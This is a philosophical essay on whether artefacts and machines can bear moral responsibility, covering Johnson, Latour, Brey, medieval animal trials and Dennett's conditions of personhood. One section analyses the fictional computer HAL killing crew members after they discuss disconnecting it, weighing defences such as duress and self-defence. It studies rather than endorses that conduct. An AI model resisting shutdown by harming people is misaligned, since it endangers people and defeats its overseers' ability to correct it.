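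Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a belief or a wish is about something or directed at it. Johnson thinks designers give artefacts a kind of intentionality by setting them up to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. A search engine can return results even for words its programmers never thought of, but it does so because they designed it to and a user typed something in. A stick also moves predictably when someone pushes it, but nobody designed it to.

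Johnson's main example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended to kill this child. But the designer made it to explode under anyone's weight, and the soldiers chose to put it in that field, so Johnson does not treat the explosion as a natural event. She says we should morally evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together. The mine is a "moral entity" because its design makes a moral difference, but it is not a moral agent.

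She says the same of a program that looks for vulnerable computers on the internet, infects them with a worm, and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but Johnson answers that they took a risk by making and releasing it, and that it learns only as they programmed it to. A critic could reply that people also learn with abilities they did not choose, and are shaped by parents and teachers. Having a maker therefore doesn't rule out moral agency, and the argument has to rest on her first condition. Her practical worry is easier to accept. If we treat computers as independent agents, we may stop examining the people who design them and come to think that technology develops by itself.

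### Dividing responsibility between maker and user

To decide how much blame each person deserves, we can ask what they intended, what they foresaw or should have foreseen, and what they could control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also describes Joel Feinberg's analysis, on which a person is at fault for a harm if their act caused it, the act was faulty because it made harm too likely, and the harm was of the sort that the act made likely.

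Suppose a firm sells an angle grinder, a hand-held tool with a fast-spinning cutting disc, without a guard. Its engineers know that discs sometimes shatter and that buyers sometimes fit the wrong size, but a guard would have added a few pounds to the price. A buyer fits a disc that is too large, despite the warning on the label, and starts cutting a railing beside a busy pavement. The disc shatters, and a piece blinds a passer-by in one eye.

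Nobody intended the injury, but the firm foresaw injuries like it and could have prevented most of them cheaply. The buyer could have used the right disc or waited until the pavement was clear. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, the firm looks reckless, and the buyer is reckless if he thought about the danger and perhaps negligent if he didn't. Both are to blame, and the grinder is only a cause.

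| Change to the story | The firm | The user |
|---|---|---|
| The firm fitted a guard, and the buyer took it off | Little or no blame, unless the guard was so awkward that most buyers would remove it | Most or all of the blame |
| There is no guard, and the buyer throws the grinder at a neighbour | To blame for a dangerous design, but not for this injury | All the blame for the injury |
| There is no guard, and the user is a trainee who has had no instruction | As much to blame as before | Perhaps no blame, but the employer who gave him the grinder is at fault |

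Feinberg's last condition explains why the firm is not to blame when the buyer throws the grinder. Leaving off the guard made injuries from shattered discs more likely, but it did not make anyone more likely to throw the machine.

Blaming the buyer more does not require us to blame the firm less. John Ladd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that one person's responsibility does not rule out another's. If two people could each have prevented an injury, both may be fully to blame for it. With computer systems, it can be hard to find even one person who is fully to blame. Helen Nissenbaum observes that the programmer whose work was faulty is typically not the user whose act led directly to the harm, and that several teams may have written different parts of the program. It is harder still when no designer or user could have foreseen the harm. In such cases, the law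 sometimes makes a firm pay without proof of fault.

### Artefacts that shape what people do

Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that the design of a thing can settle a political question. His best-known example is the bridges over the parkways from New York City to the beaches of Long Island. According to Winner, the official Robert Moses built them too low for buses to pass under. This kept out poor and Black New Yorkers, who often had no car, and continued to do so after Moses lost power.

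In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges calls the story counterfactual because the parkways' rules kept buses off them, whatever the height of the bridges. In *A Baleia e o Reator*, the Portuguese edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner cites a man named Koppelman, who recalled that the low bridges were meant to keep poor city residents from the beach. Winner adds that, whatever one thinks of the bridges, they can inspire a search for other examples.

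Even if the story is true, it is not much of a problem for Johnson, since Moses would have intended the bridges' effect. Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is more difficult. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which was too expensive for small farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. The researchers wanted to harvest tomatoes efficiently, but their machine also changed who could make a living growing them.

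The French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour went further than Winner. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) describes deciding, in a bad mood one morning, to drive without his seat belt. His car flashed a light and sounded an alarm, and after twenty seconds he put the belt on. He asks whether the morality was in him or in the car. He thinks sociologists who study only people cannot explain why people behave as well as they do, because objects cause much of that good behaviour.

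To find out what an artefact does, Latour imagines what people would have to do without it. In winter, somebody has to shut the front door of a building. The owners can train every visitor to do it, hire a porter or fit an automatic door-closer. Latour calls handing over a task in this way "delegation". He calls the behaviour that the door-closer then requires of visitors "prescription". If the closer has a strong spring, they must hurry through or the door will hit them. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but Latour's grandmother and small nephews could not push the door open, although nobody had meant to keep them out.

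A speed bump similarly takes the place of a police officer, and its French name means "a policeman lying down". A FutureLearn course page explains that, for Latour, the bump changes the driver's goal from not endangering people to not damaging the car, though the driver slows down either way.

Latour also has an answer to Johnson's point that computers cannot act without designers and users. He argues that people seldom act without things either. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, Latour (1999) writes that flying is done by a whole association of planes, airports, launch pads and ticket counters. A man who only wanted to injure someone may want to kill once he has a gun in his hand. Latour concludes that the actor is the man and the gun together, and that responsibility for the action must be shared among the "actants", his word for the people and things that play a part in it.

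The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek rejects Latour's equal treatment of people and things but agrees that technologies shape moral choices. In *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, Verbeek (2008) considers how scans affect decisions about abortion. A scan shows the fetus apart from the woman's body, and it may reveal a disorder while abortion is still possible. The parents then face a decision that earlier parents never had to make, and even refusing the scan is a choice. A critical review in Public Discourse quotes Verbeek as saying that ultrasound had "reorganized the relations" between him, his wife and their unborn child. In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek (2006) describes engineers as doing "ethics by other means", since their designs partly settle how people will act.

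### Moral factors without moral agency

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, accepts much of this but denies that it makes artefacts moral agents. He notes that some who call them agents, including Johnson herself in earlier work with Thomas Powers, defend the word mainly as a useful way to draw attention to design. Brey agrees that we should judge a concept by its usefulness, but he thinks calling artefacts moral agents would obscure too much, because the term would no longer pick out beings that can deliberate about right and wrong and answer for what they do.

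A speed bump has no beliefs or desires about cars. Brey says that cars slow down because designers and traffic planners intended them to and built the bump for that purpose. We can reason with a police officer, but we can only build, change or remove a bump. A father rushing an injured child to hospital could explain himself to an officer, who might wave him through. If the officer understood and still stopped him out of spite, the father could blame the officer.

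The same example weakens Latour's argument from dependence. The officer depends on a radio, a uniform and a body of law, but can still understand the father's reason, which the bump cannot do no matter how many planners and engineers helped produce it.

Brey uses the term "moral factor" for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or how people behave. A moral factor can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. If the aim is safe driving, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, while a pothole that slows cars down is an accidental one. Oil poured on the road to cause a crash is an intentional negative factor. People, animals and natural objects can all be moral factors, but when an artefact is involved, Brey assigns responsibility only to human beings.

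The category of accidental negative factors is very broad. It would include both the gust and the faulty door that each knocked the woman down the steps, since nobody intended either fall. Johnson's account does more to separate them, because it directs us to the people who designed, installed and looked after the door.

### Whether technology is morally neutral

The best-known statement of the neutrality claim is the American National Rifle Association's slogan, "Guns don't kill people; people kill people." Joseph Pitt defended the claim in a 2014 essay named after the slogan. He argued that Moses's bridges contain stone and mortar but no values, because only people have values.

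The claim is right if it means that we cannot blame the gun. When Latour says that people and things must share responsibility, he does not separate causal from moral responsibility. The gun helps cause the death, but it bears none of the guilt, and the gunman is no less guilty for using it. Latour (2002) reports that colleagues reproached him for confusing the moral reason that people must have among themselves with the functional relations of objects, and their criticism has merit, at least about blame.

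The claim is wrong if it means that artefacts make no moral difference, or that only their use matters. An angry person with a gun can do more harm, and do it faster, than the same person without one. The objection to neutrality does not require values to be in the stone, so Pitt may be right that we will not find them by inspecting it. Steps at the entrance to a polling station keep out voters in wheelchairs, whatever the architect intended, but would not do so if there were a ramp beside them. Brey likewise denies that morality "resides" in an artefact independently of its surroundings, but still calls it a fallacy to think that artefacts are neutral.

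The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that believing technology is neutral can also hide our responsibility for choosing to use a technology, and for choosing one over another. *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, says that technology is never really neutral, but that everyone involved in designing and using it has some say in its moral significance. The view that artefacts carry only the morality of their makers and users is therefore defensible as a view about who can be blamed. The tomato harvester shows that it would be false as a claim that artefacts do only what their makers and users intend.

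### Courts that tried things and animals

In classical Athens, a court at the Prytaneion heard cases against objects that had killed someone. Demosthenes mentions stones and pieces of wood or iron that had struck a person when nobody knew who had thrown them. The Athenians cast such objects beyond their borders. Plato kept the practice for the imaginary city in his *Laws* and applied it to animals as well, but he exempted lightning and anything else that the gods might throw. Many historians connect these trials with the belief that a killing polluted the community until it removed the killer.

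Under the English law of deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", the Crown could claim an object or animal that had caused a person's death, or its value, supposedly for pious uses. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone explained that if a man fell to his death while climbing the wheel of a standing cart, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If the cart ran over him, the owner forfeited the whole cart and its load, because their weight had made the injury worse. These rules were based on causation rather than guilt. Blackstone traced the practice to superstition, but he also thought it fairly punished owners, whose negligence was partly to blame for such accidents.

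Juries often set the value low, but some deodands after railway accidents were very large. After a crash at Sonning in 1841, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the train. The historian Elisabeth Cawthon has argued that juries in this period used deodands to censure employers and companies for deaths at work. In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand and allowed the families of people killed through someone else's fault to sue for compensation.

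European animal trials look more like blame. At Savigny in Burgundy in 1457, a court sentenced a sow to death for killing a young boy. Her six piglets had blood on them, but the court did not convict them because nobody could prove they had taken part. Church courts also heard cases against rats, locusts and weevils, and cursed them or ordered them to leave. According to one story, the French lawyer Barthélemy de Chasseneuz defended the rats of Autun by arguing that they could not come to court safely because of the cats on the way.

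Scholars disagree about the purpose of these trials. E. P. Evans, whose 1906 book made them widely known, attributed them largely to superstition and a crude idea of retribution. Paul Schiff Berman argues that they helped communities make sense of a shocking event and restore order. The economist Peter Leeson thinks that church courts tried vermin to strengthen belief in the church's supernatural punishments, so that people would pay their tithes.

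None of these purposes requires anyone to have believed that a pig could understand a moral demand, although some people may have believed it. The Savigny court did ask which animals had taken part, as it would have asked about human defendants. The trial is awkward for the view that being responsible just means being a target of a society's practice of blame, because the sow would then have been responsible in 1457. It is less awkward for the view that blame must fit its target, since a society can be mistaken about what fits. In the thirteenth century, the French jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir had already complained that hanging a sow for killing a child was a waste of justice, because animals do not know good from evil.

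## Dennett on what makes a system a person who can be held responsible

In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Dennett, like Beaumanoir, holds that a responsible person needs certain abilities. But he also thinks that our treating something as a person is "to some extent" part of what makes it one. This combination comes from his earlier work on how people predict what things will do.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

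In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines playing chess against a computer and describes three ways, which he calls stances, of predicting its next move.

From the *physical stance*, the player starts with the machine's physical state and uses the laws of nature to trace what happens in every circuit until the machine produces a move. This would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. We usually take this stance only when something isn't working, as when we say that the computer won't answer because nobody has plugged it in.

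A player who takes the *design stance* ignores the circuits and predicts the chess computer's moves from its program, assuming that every part works as designed. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

From the *intentional stance*, the player treats the computer as a rational opponent that wants to checkmate him and knows where the pieces are. He works out its best move and expects the computer to make it. This is much quicker than predicting from the design stance, but riskier. Either prediction fails if a part breaks, but the one from the intentional stance also fails if the program is badly designed and misses the best move.

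An intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A mouse is one, since we can predict without having studied mice that it will avoid a hole where it sees a cat and go to one where it sees cheese. A chess computer is another, though Dennett does not claim that it *really* has beliefs. We could call them "information" instead and make the same predictions. The definition does not make the computer a moral agent either. We can take the intentional stance to play against it, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it, and he thinks that none of these choices is right or wrong in itself.

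We take the intentional stance towards one another nearly all the time. When somebody does something unexpected, we suppose that he didn't hear us, or that he wants something we hadn't thought of, before we decide that he is irrational. In extreme cases we give up the intentional stance and use something like the design stance. Dennett gives the example of an asylum attendant who manipulates a patient who compulsively resists every suggestion. Treating someone this way is close to what Strawson called the objective attitude, but Strawson's distinction differs from Dennett's. A general can predict an enemy's rational choices while feeling neither resentment nor gratitude, so we can take the intentional stance towards something without holding it responsible.

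### Explaining one movement in two ways

Malcolm's *The Conceivability of Mechanism* describes mechanism as the view that a theory could completely explain human movements, except those that external forces produce, without mentioning any purpose. Such a theory would explain a man's walk across a room in the same way whether or not he meant to open a window. One might conclude that people never really act for reasons and are never to blame for acting on bad ones.

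Dennett took up this worry in his 1973 essay *Mechanism and Responsibility*. As *Tropism and Equivocation* quotes him, he thought that mechanism "is here to stay", whereas determinism goes in and out of fashion. The worry rests on the assumption that a full mechanical explanation of a movement makes any explanation by reasons "otiose", or idle, which Dennett denied.

An action can have both a mechanical explanation and an explanation by reasons. Every move the chess computer makes has a mechanical explanation, but "It moved the rook to stop the checkmate" also explains the move, and is the explanation its opponent needs. Similarly, a complete account of the nerves and muscles in the malicious man's arm would not show that he didn't push the woman out of spite. Only some kinds of mechanism rule out a reason. If a seizure threw his arm forward, for example, no reason against pushing her could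 have stopped it. In *Mechanism and Rationality*, Williamson (1988) defends the opposite view, that mechanical explanations and explanations by reasons are incompatible.

The 1973 essay also describes the personal or moral stance, in which we treat something as a proper object of moral commitment. *Functionalism and Moral Personhood* (Wilson, 1984) quotes Dennett as saying that the choice to adopt this stance, too, is "relative to ends and desires and not provably right or wrong". This seems to let anyone decide who counts as a person, though Dennett added that he had to see himself as a person.

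### The six conditions of personhood

An intentional system can be very simple. Dennett says that we can predict, within narrow limits, that a potted ivy will grow round a corner because it "wants" the light. Loggers in Maine told him that pines don't like to get their feet wet. A person in the moral sense, by which he means an accountable agent with rights and responsibilities, must be more than this. He gives six conditions:

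1. A person is rational.
2. We can ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to it.
3. Others take a certain stance towards it.
4. It can reciprocate by taking that stance towards others.
5. It can communicate verbally.
6. It is conscious in a special way, which amounts to self-consciousness.

Anything that meets one of the first three conditions meets them all, because taking the intentional stance towards something means ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it is rational. Together they define an intentional system, so even the ivy meets them to a very slight degree.

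The fourth condition, reciprocity, requires a being to take the intentional stance towards others, which means having beliefs or desires about their beliefs and desires. A dog's desire for its supper is first-order, but if it wants its master to believe something, that desire is second-order and the dog is a higher-order intentional system. Without any higher-order states, a being could react to what people do but could not treat them as having minds. Reciprocity in this sense need not be friendly, since a swindler has to think carefully about what his victim believes.

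It is often hard to tell whether an animal meets this condition. Dennett adopts the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule that we should ascribe no more intelligence than we need to explain the behaviour. A begging dog may treat its master merely as a machine that gives supper when a dog begs. Peter Ashley told Dennett about a dog that whimpered for his chair without success, then scratched at the front door. When he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have intended him to believe that she wanted to go out, which would be a third-order intention. But she may only have learned that scratching makes him walk to the door.

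Some birds that nest near the ground pretend to have a broken wing, which draws predators away from the nest. The behaviour is rigid and instinctive, but Dennett says the bird is "as much a second-order Intentional system as any man", because we explain the trick by its use in deceiving predators. He doesn't think the bird, or anything else, has to have this plan in mind, which makes the fourth condition rather easy to meet. Nobody would hold the bird responsible for lying, so it is mainly the last two conditions that separate responsible agents from other animals.

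The fifth condition is verbal communication, which Dennett explains using the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of meaning. In its first version, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends to produce a response in her audience, intends the audience to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to help produce the response. Suppose a father leaves out the china his daughter has broken for his wife to see. He wants his wife to believe something, but he has not *told* her anything, because his plan would work even if she never realised he had left it there. If he tells her instead, he intends her to recognise that he intends her to believe it. This is a third-order intention, so verbal communication depends on the fourth condition.

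Few people are aware of having such complicated intentions when they say they will be late for supper, so Dennett concludes that the intentions are usually unconscious. He also denies that programmers in the 1970s communicated with computers in this sense, since a program ran whether or not the machine recognised what the programmer intended. He does not rule out that later computers might be different.

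The sixth condition connects these abilities with responsibility. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, Dennett says that a person is responsible for an intentional action only if they were aware of what they were doing. Otherwise they would be in no special position to answer the question "Why did you do that?" Only someone who can ask and answer such questions can be argued out of a course of action, and a being that cannot listen to reason about some matter is not responsible for it. Dennett's requirement is much like that of R. Jay Wallace and Watson. In a note, he allows that people can also be responsible for things they should have been aware of, if these were foreseeable consequences of what they knowingly did. The man with the mattress, for example, at least knew that he was carrying it out of the door.

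Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons have second-order volitions, which are desires about which of their desires should move them to act. A drug addict may want heroin and also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt called a being with desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton", and he included small children and all nonhuman animals in this group. Dennett adds that to act on a second-order volition, we have to treat ourselves much as we would treat somebody else. We ask ourselves what our motives are, and then argue with ourselves, or try threats and bribes. He thinks this has to be conscious, unlike the intentions behind ordinary speech.

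### Why any passing grade would be arbitrary

Dennett calls the six conditions necessary, but he won't say they are jointly sufficient. If we interpret them strictly, nothing would meet them, since nobody is perfectly rational. We could accept an approximation, but then we would need a "passing grade", and he thinks any choice of one would be arbitrary.

Dennett's ideal of a person also includes justice. The political philosopher John Rawls derived principles of justice from what rational, self-interested parties would agree to under certain constraints. Dennett takes this to show that creatures fall short of being persons to the extent that they do not deal justly with one another. So if a man knowingly and freely does something terrible, our evidence that he is guilty is also a reason to doubt that he is a person at all, and Dennett thinks nothing could settle that doubt.

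Excusing every wrongdoer in this way would be a mistake. The malicious man's push shows that he did not act justly, not that he was unable to, just as staying on the beach doesn't show that someone can't swim. Dennett's point about the passing grade is easier to accept, though it has limits. An examiner's choice between 40 and 45 per cent as the pass mark may be arbitrary, but a blank script fails either way. Similarly, the ivy falls below any plausible threshold for being a responsible person.

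### Who beat Kasparov

Dennett applied these ideas to machines in an essay first published in 1997 as *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), the version MIT Press put online, begins with an accident at a Kawasaki factory in Japan. A repairman failed to follow the instructions for shutting down a robotic arm, and the arm pushed him against a machine that crushed him. A Philadelphia newspaper reported the death in 1981, presumably because readers could imagine that a robot had evil intentions.

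Murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, but Dennett points out that this does not include any capacity for guilt, remorse or other emotion. A cold-blooded murderer is no less guilty for feeling nothing. Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could have a guilty mind because he has purposes and beliefs. Dennett thought many computer programs already had these in a minimal form.

Dennett discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue took a pawn elsewhere. Dennett says that Murray Campbell, one of its designers, would never have dared to do this. He gives Deep Blue the credit because its designers did not find the winning moves. We can congratulate the designers too, just as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers, although it was Kasparov himself who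 went on to win the match.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that whatever a computer achieves is really its designers' achievement. It does less to show that Deep Blue deserves moral praise. We can admire its moves without holding it responsible for them, and Smart compared this kind of praise to grading apples. Dennett agrees that Deep Blue falls short of full moral responsibility. It cannot consider cheating, and nothing else it could do on the board would be morally wrong. A human grandmaster might have a duty to lose on purpose, perhaps to save a life, and we could blame him for winning. Deep Blue could not take such a reason into account.

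To become responsible, Deep Blue would first need far richer information about the world and ways of coping with it in real time. It would also need to monitor its own thinking, notice bad habits and change them. It already avoids searching the same branch of moves twice, but only because its designers built it that way. With flexible control over its own beliefs and desires, it would be a higher-order intentional system, which Dennett calls "a necessary precondition for moral responsibility".

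It would also have to know something about human life, including a little understanding or empathy. Dennett sets this requirement low, because we don't excuse people for being obtuse about others. He thought the practical way for a machine to gain this knowledge was to spend years learning in a body, and he had hopes for Cog, a humanoid robot that a team at MIT was building to go through a kind of childhood. But if programmers could write the finished mind by hand, with false memories of a childhood, he thought it should have the same moral standing as a mind that had lived through one. Fischer and Ravizza would disagree about its standing as an agent, since they think people must come to own the mechanisms they act from.

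### HAL's possible defences

HAL is the computer that runs the spaceship in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When it appears to malfunction, the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole discuss disconnecting it. HAL then kills Poole and three hibernating crew members. Dennett finds signs of higher-order intentionality in what HAL says. It remarks that it has never seen anything quite like this before, so it notices that something is new as well as reacting to it. It also tells Dave that it has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission. HAL may or may not be sincere, since a being that can mean what it says can also be insincere.

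Dennett considers whether HAL could offer any of the defences open to a human killer, starting with insanity. When HAL says it is afraid, this may be just a stock phrase, but HAL may have internal states that serve some of the functions of emotions, such as shifting its attention and setting priorities. If so, a damaged chip or the stress of the mission could have upset these states and diminished HAL's responsibility, as it would a person's. Dennett leaves open whether such states would be real emotions. He does think HAL would have good use for them, because the neurologist Antonio Damasio found that some patients with brain damage made poor practical decisions when their emotions no longer guided them. A guilty mind may not require emotion, but a machine might need something like it to make sensible decisions quickly.

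The second defence is brainwashing. HAL's makers trained it for the mission, and training can make people either more or less responsible. Dennett asks whether an agent can still think for itself afterwards, so that new evidence and arguments can change its mind. The only sign that HAL can't is that it made a mistake, although computers of its type were supposedly incapable of error. He thinks this supposed infallibility is the weakest point in the story, since a program that saves time by taking risky shortcuts must sometimes go wrong.

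Duress is a different defence, because it assumes that the agent is rational and had an overwhelming reason to do harm. Dennett would tell a jury that disconnecting HAL was assault, not murder, because Dave removed its memory units without destroying them. If HAL did not know that disconnection was reversible, its ignorance might excuse it, and its trainers might be to blame for not explaining this to it. HAL may also have believed that the mission would fail without it. Dennett ends by asking what we would do in HAL's place if we thought the mission mattered more than anything.

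Self-defence is a much weaker argument for killing the three hibernating crew members than for killing Poole, since they were not threatening HAL. A human captain who killed them for the sake of the mission would have a hard time persuading a jury. The choice of defence also matters, because severe insanity or brainwashing might exempt HAL altogether, while duress would only excuse it.

### Whether treating something as an agent makes it one

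A sceptic can reply to HAL's lawyer that a computer does not have beliefs just because we find it useful to talk as if it did. Young, in *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood* (1979), argues that almost anything would pass Dennett's test. If a television broke down and the sound waves from Young's angry voice happened to repair it, he could say that the set had wanted to upset him, realised that he was angry and felt sorry. He could even say that two bodies in space love each other and try to please each other by varying their gravitational attraction. These stories predict what happens, so by Dennett's test stones and planets would be higher-order intentional systems. If Dennett replied that only things which *really* have beliefs count, Young thinks there might be no persons.

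Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a general answer to the "as if" objection. He says that a pattern in some data is real, whether or not anybody has noticed it, if we can describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. For example, suppose 900 black and white dots show five black bars with a few stray dots. Saying "ten black, then ten white, and so on" and then listing the exceptions is shorter than listing the colour of every dot. If the dots were completely random, no description would be shorter than the full list.

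Dennett's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either on or off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, and is on at the next step if exactly three are. Otherwise it is off. With enough cells, somebody could in principle build a chess-playing computer on this grid. To predict its moves from the physical stance, we would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could instead predict its next move by working out the best one. She would sometimes be wrong, but she would save a great deal of work. In the same way, we can predict that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him, without tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his eyes to his muscles.

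Dennett calls his view "mild realism". He doesn't require beliefs to be separate structures in the brain, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor did, but he thinks they are real enough because the pattern they describe in behaviour is real. Astrologers also claim to see patterns in events, but he notes that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them.

This deals fairly well with Young's examples. We must already know the law of gravitation to say how strongly two planets "love" each other, so the love story saves us no work. The story about the television is worse, because it would lead us to expect that a calm but serious threat might also work, when only certain sound waves will.

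Dennett's 1991 account also helps with an objection Wilson bases on people's different goals. A robber who only wants to tie someone up can take the physical stance towards him. Wilson concludes that, on Dennett's view, the victim would then not be a person for the robber, though he might be one for everybody else. Dennett had left himself open to this objection in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it. On the 1991 account, the pattern in the victim's behaviour is there even if the robber ignores it. Wilson also thought that psychologists would have to give up moral commitment altogether if they learned to predict everyone from the design stance, but the pattern would still be there in that case too.

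Other objections depend on what we mean by "person". Wilson says Dennett's conditions leave out infants and people in comas, to whom we have strong obligations. Young argues that we would still grant rights to a man, Jones, who is paralysed, deaf, blind and badly brain-damaged, and has only simple desires, such as to eat and to live. Both are right about what we owe these people, but this shows that they are moral patients, not that they are agents. Dennett caused some of the confusion by using "person" for a being with both rights and responsibilities. Young also thinks we could praise Jones for his courage in wanting to live. Aristotle's example of the wounded beast suggests that we couldn't, because courage seems to require some understanding of what one is facing.

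Young's other example, Grundy, is harder. Grundy is an intelligent creature who has no beliefs about anybody's beliefs. He takes human beings for hostile machines and kills them, and Young thinks we would hold him accountable. We would certainly have to stop him. But if Grundy has no idea that anyone else has a mind, he could not understand our resentment, and confining him would make more sense than blaming him. Young adds that the law holds employers strictly liable for some injuries, whatever they intended. But as with the *Model Penal Code*'s exceptions, legal liability does not always imply blame.

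*Real Patterns* also raises a difficulty for judgements of responsibility. Dennett imagines two observers who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the years, but they disagree in some important cases, even about whether she will kill herself. He argues that there may be no deeper fact about which account gives her real beliefs. Many interpretations are plainly wrong, so such ties may be rare. But criminal courts often have to decide whether a defendant meant to cause a death or only knew that it would result. If Dennett is right, there could be cases in which neither answer is the true one.

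## Dennett's levels of competence and how responsibility grows with them

Dennett's six conditions set out what a person must be able to do. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), he gave a simplified history of how these abilities arose, using four kinds of creature. In each kind, good behaviour comes from trying out possibilities and keeping the ones that work, so he called the sequence the Tower of Generate and Test.

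### Four kinds of creature

*Darwinian* creatures inherit fixed behaviour. A swimming bacterium changes direction less often while the sugar around it is increasing, so it tends to drift towards food. If someone adds a slow poison to the sugar, the bacterium will still swim into it. Only later generations can do better, because bacteria that happen to avoid the poison leave more descendants.

*Skinnerian* creatures, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, can also learn from reward during their own lives. A hungry pigeon pecks at one thing after another until pecking a certain disc brings grain, and then it pecks that disc more often. What it finds rewarding still depends on inheritance. *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (Clatterbuck, 2018) quotes Dennett's remark that variants which flee good things and approach bad ones "soon eliminate themselves". Learning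 by trial and error is also dangerous, since the first mistake may be fatal.

*Popperian* creatures reduce this danger by trying out actions in an inner model of the world before they act. The philosopher Karl Popper said this lets our hypotheses die in our stead. A rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops and looks down one path and then the other, and recordings from its brain suggest it is running through the routes in advance. Dennett thought mammals, birds and many simpler animals could do something like this.

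In Reason's *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview about his book *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett describes a similar step using a distinction from the AI theorist Gary Drescher. A situation-action machine has a list of rules such as "In situation X, do A", and follows them without knowing why. A choice machine works out the likely result of each option and chooses by how much it values those results. Dennett says both are machines, but the choice machine is much freer.

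*Gregorian* creatures think with tools from their culture. They are named after the British psychologist Richard Gregory, who pointed out that a well-designed tool makes its user more intelligent. Someone with scissors can cut cloth neatly even if they could not have invented scissors. Words are the most important of these tools. In Clatterbuck's example, someone who says "hammer" to a carpenter can get two pieces of wood joined better than he could have imagined. Gregorian creatures can also think about their own models and ask which one suits the case, whereas a rat at a fork can compare two paths but cannot ask whether it compared them carefully enough. The man with the mattress can recall a neighbour's story about an accident, turn it into a rule about carrying things through doors, and criticise himself for breaking the rule.

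### Competence, comprehension and "sorta"

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, so its foster parents bring all their food to it. The chick does this well without knowing why it works, which Dennett calls competence without comprehension. The behaviour has what he calls a free-floating rationale, a good reason that nobody ever had to think of for the chick to act as it does. The behaviour of a bird that pretends to have a broken wing also has such a rationale.

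Dennett can defend calling this benefit a reason because it explains why cuckoos behave this way, and anyone who understands it can predict that the behaviour would probably die out if the benefit disappeared. But it isn't a reason *for the chick* in the sense that matters to blame. The chick would push the eggs out even if its foster parents had unlimited food, so it is not responding to the reason.

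Many cases fall between the cuckoo and an adult who knows exactly why she is doing something. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), Dennett describes them with the word "sorta". A small child says that her daddy is a doctor. She may know that he helps sick people but not that he needed training. Dennett says that she sorta believes and sorta understands what she says. As she learns more, she comes to understand it as fully as most people do, but this doesn't happen on any particular day.

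Dennett also needs this idea to explain how brains can understand anything. If understanding always required a part of the brain that already understood, the explanation would never end. He told the magazine Reason that homunculi, or little men in the head, "are fine as long as they're stupid". He replaces each homunculus with a team of stupider ones, and each of those with a team of even stupider ones, until the jobs are so simple that a machine could do them.

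"Sorta" can misleadingly make any resemblance look like a lesser degree of the same thing. A painting of a fire resembles a fire, but it is not sorta hot. The word seems justified when the lesser case can do some of what the full case can. The child passes this test easily because she can draw a few correct conclusions from the fact that her father is a doctor. A thermostat that "believes" the room is cold barely passes, because it can use the belief only to turn on the heating.

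### Clatterbuck's doubts about the rule for animals

Dennett's rule for animals, a version of Lloyd Morgan's, is that we should not credit an animal with comprehension if competence alone could explain what it does. Clatterbuck points out that such a rule is only as good as its assumptions about what minds there are and how they evolved. The primatologist Frans de Waal has argued from a different assumption, that if chimpanzees behave as we do, the simplest explanation is that similar psychological processes are at work. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, agrees that this explanation is the simplest but advises us to resist it, because nature is full of competence without comprehension.

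Clatterbuck also asks how Popperian creatures can work without comprehension. When an animal tests actions in its inner model, something has to choose between the results. The actions' real effects can't settle the choice, because the animal hasn't acted yet. An inner judge could make the choice, but a judge that understood the results would already have the comprehension that Dennett says such creatures don't need.

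Dennett answers that a creature could choose by quick feelings, since an imagined option may simply feel attractive or repellent. He compares this to the Garcia effect, in which an animal learns from one bad experience to avoid something by its smell. A rat with this mechanism learns faster than an ordinary Skinnerian creature, but it is easy to trick because it relies on the smell and has no better model of the danger. It belongs somewhere between the Skinnerian and Popperian kinds. Dennett adds that he always meant the four kinds as cartoons. This is a good answer to the question about choosing, and it makes the differences between the tower's levels more gradual.

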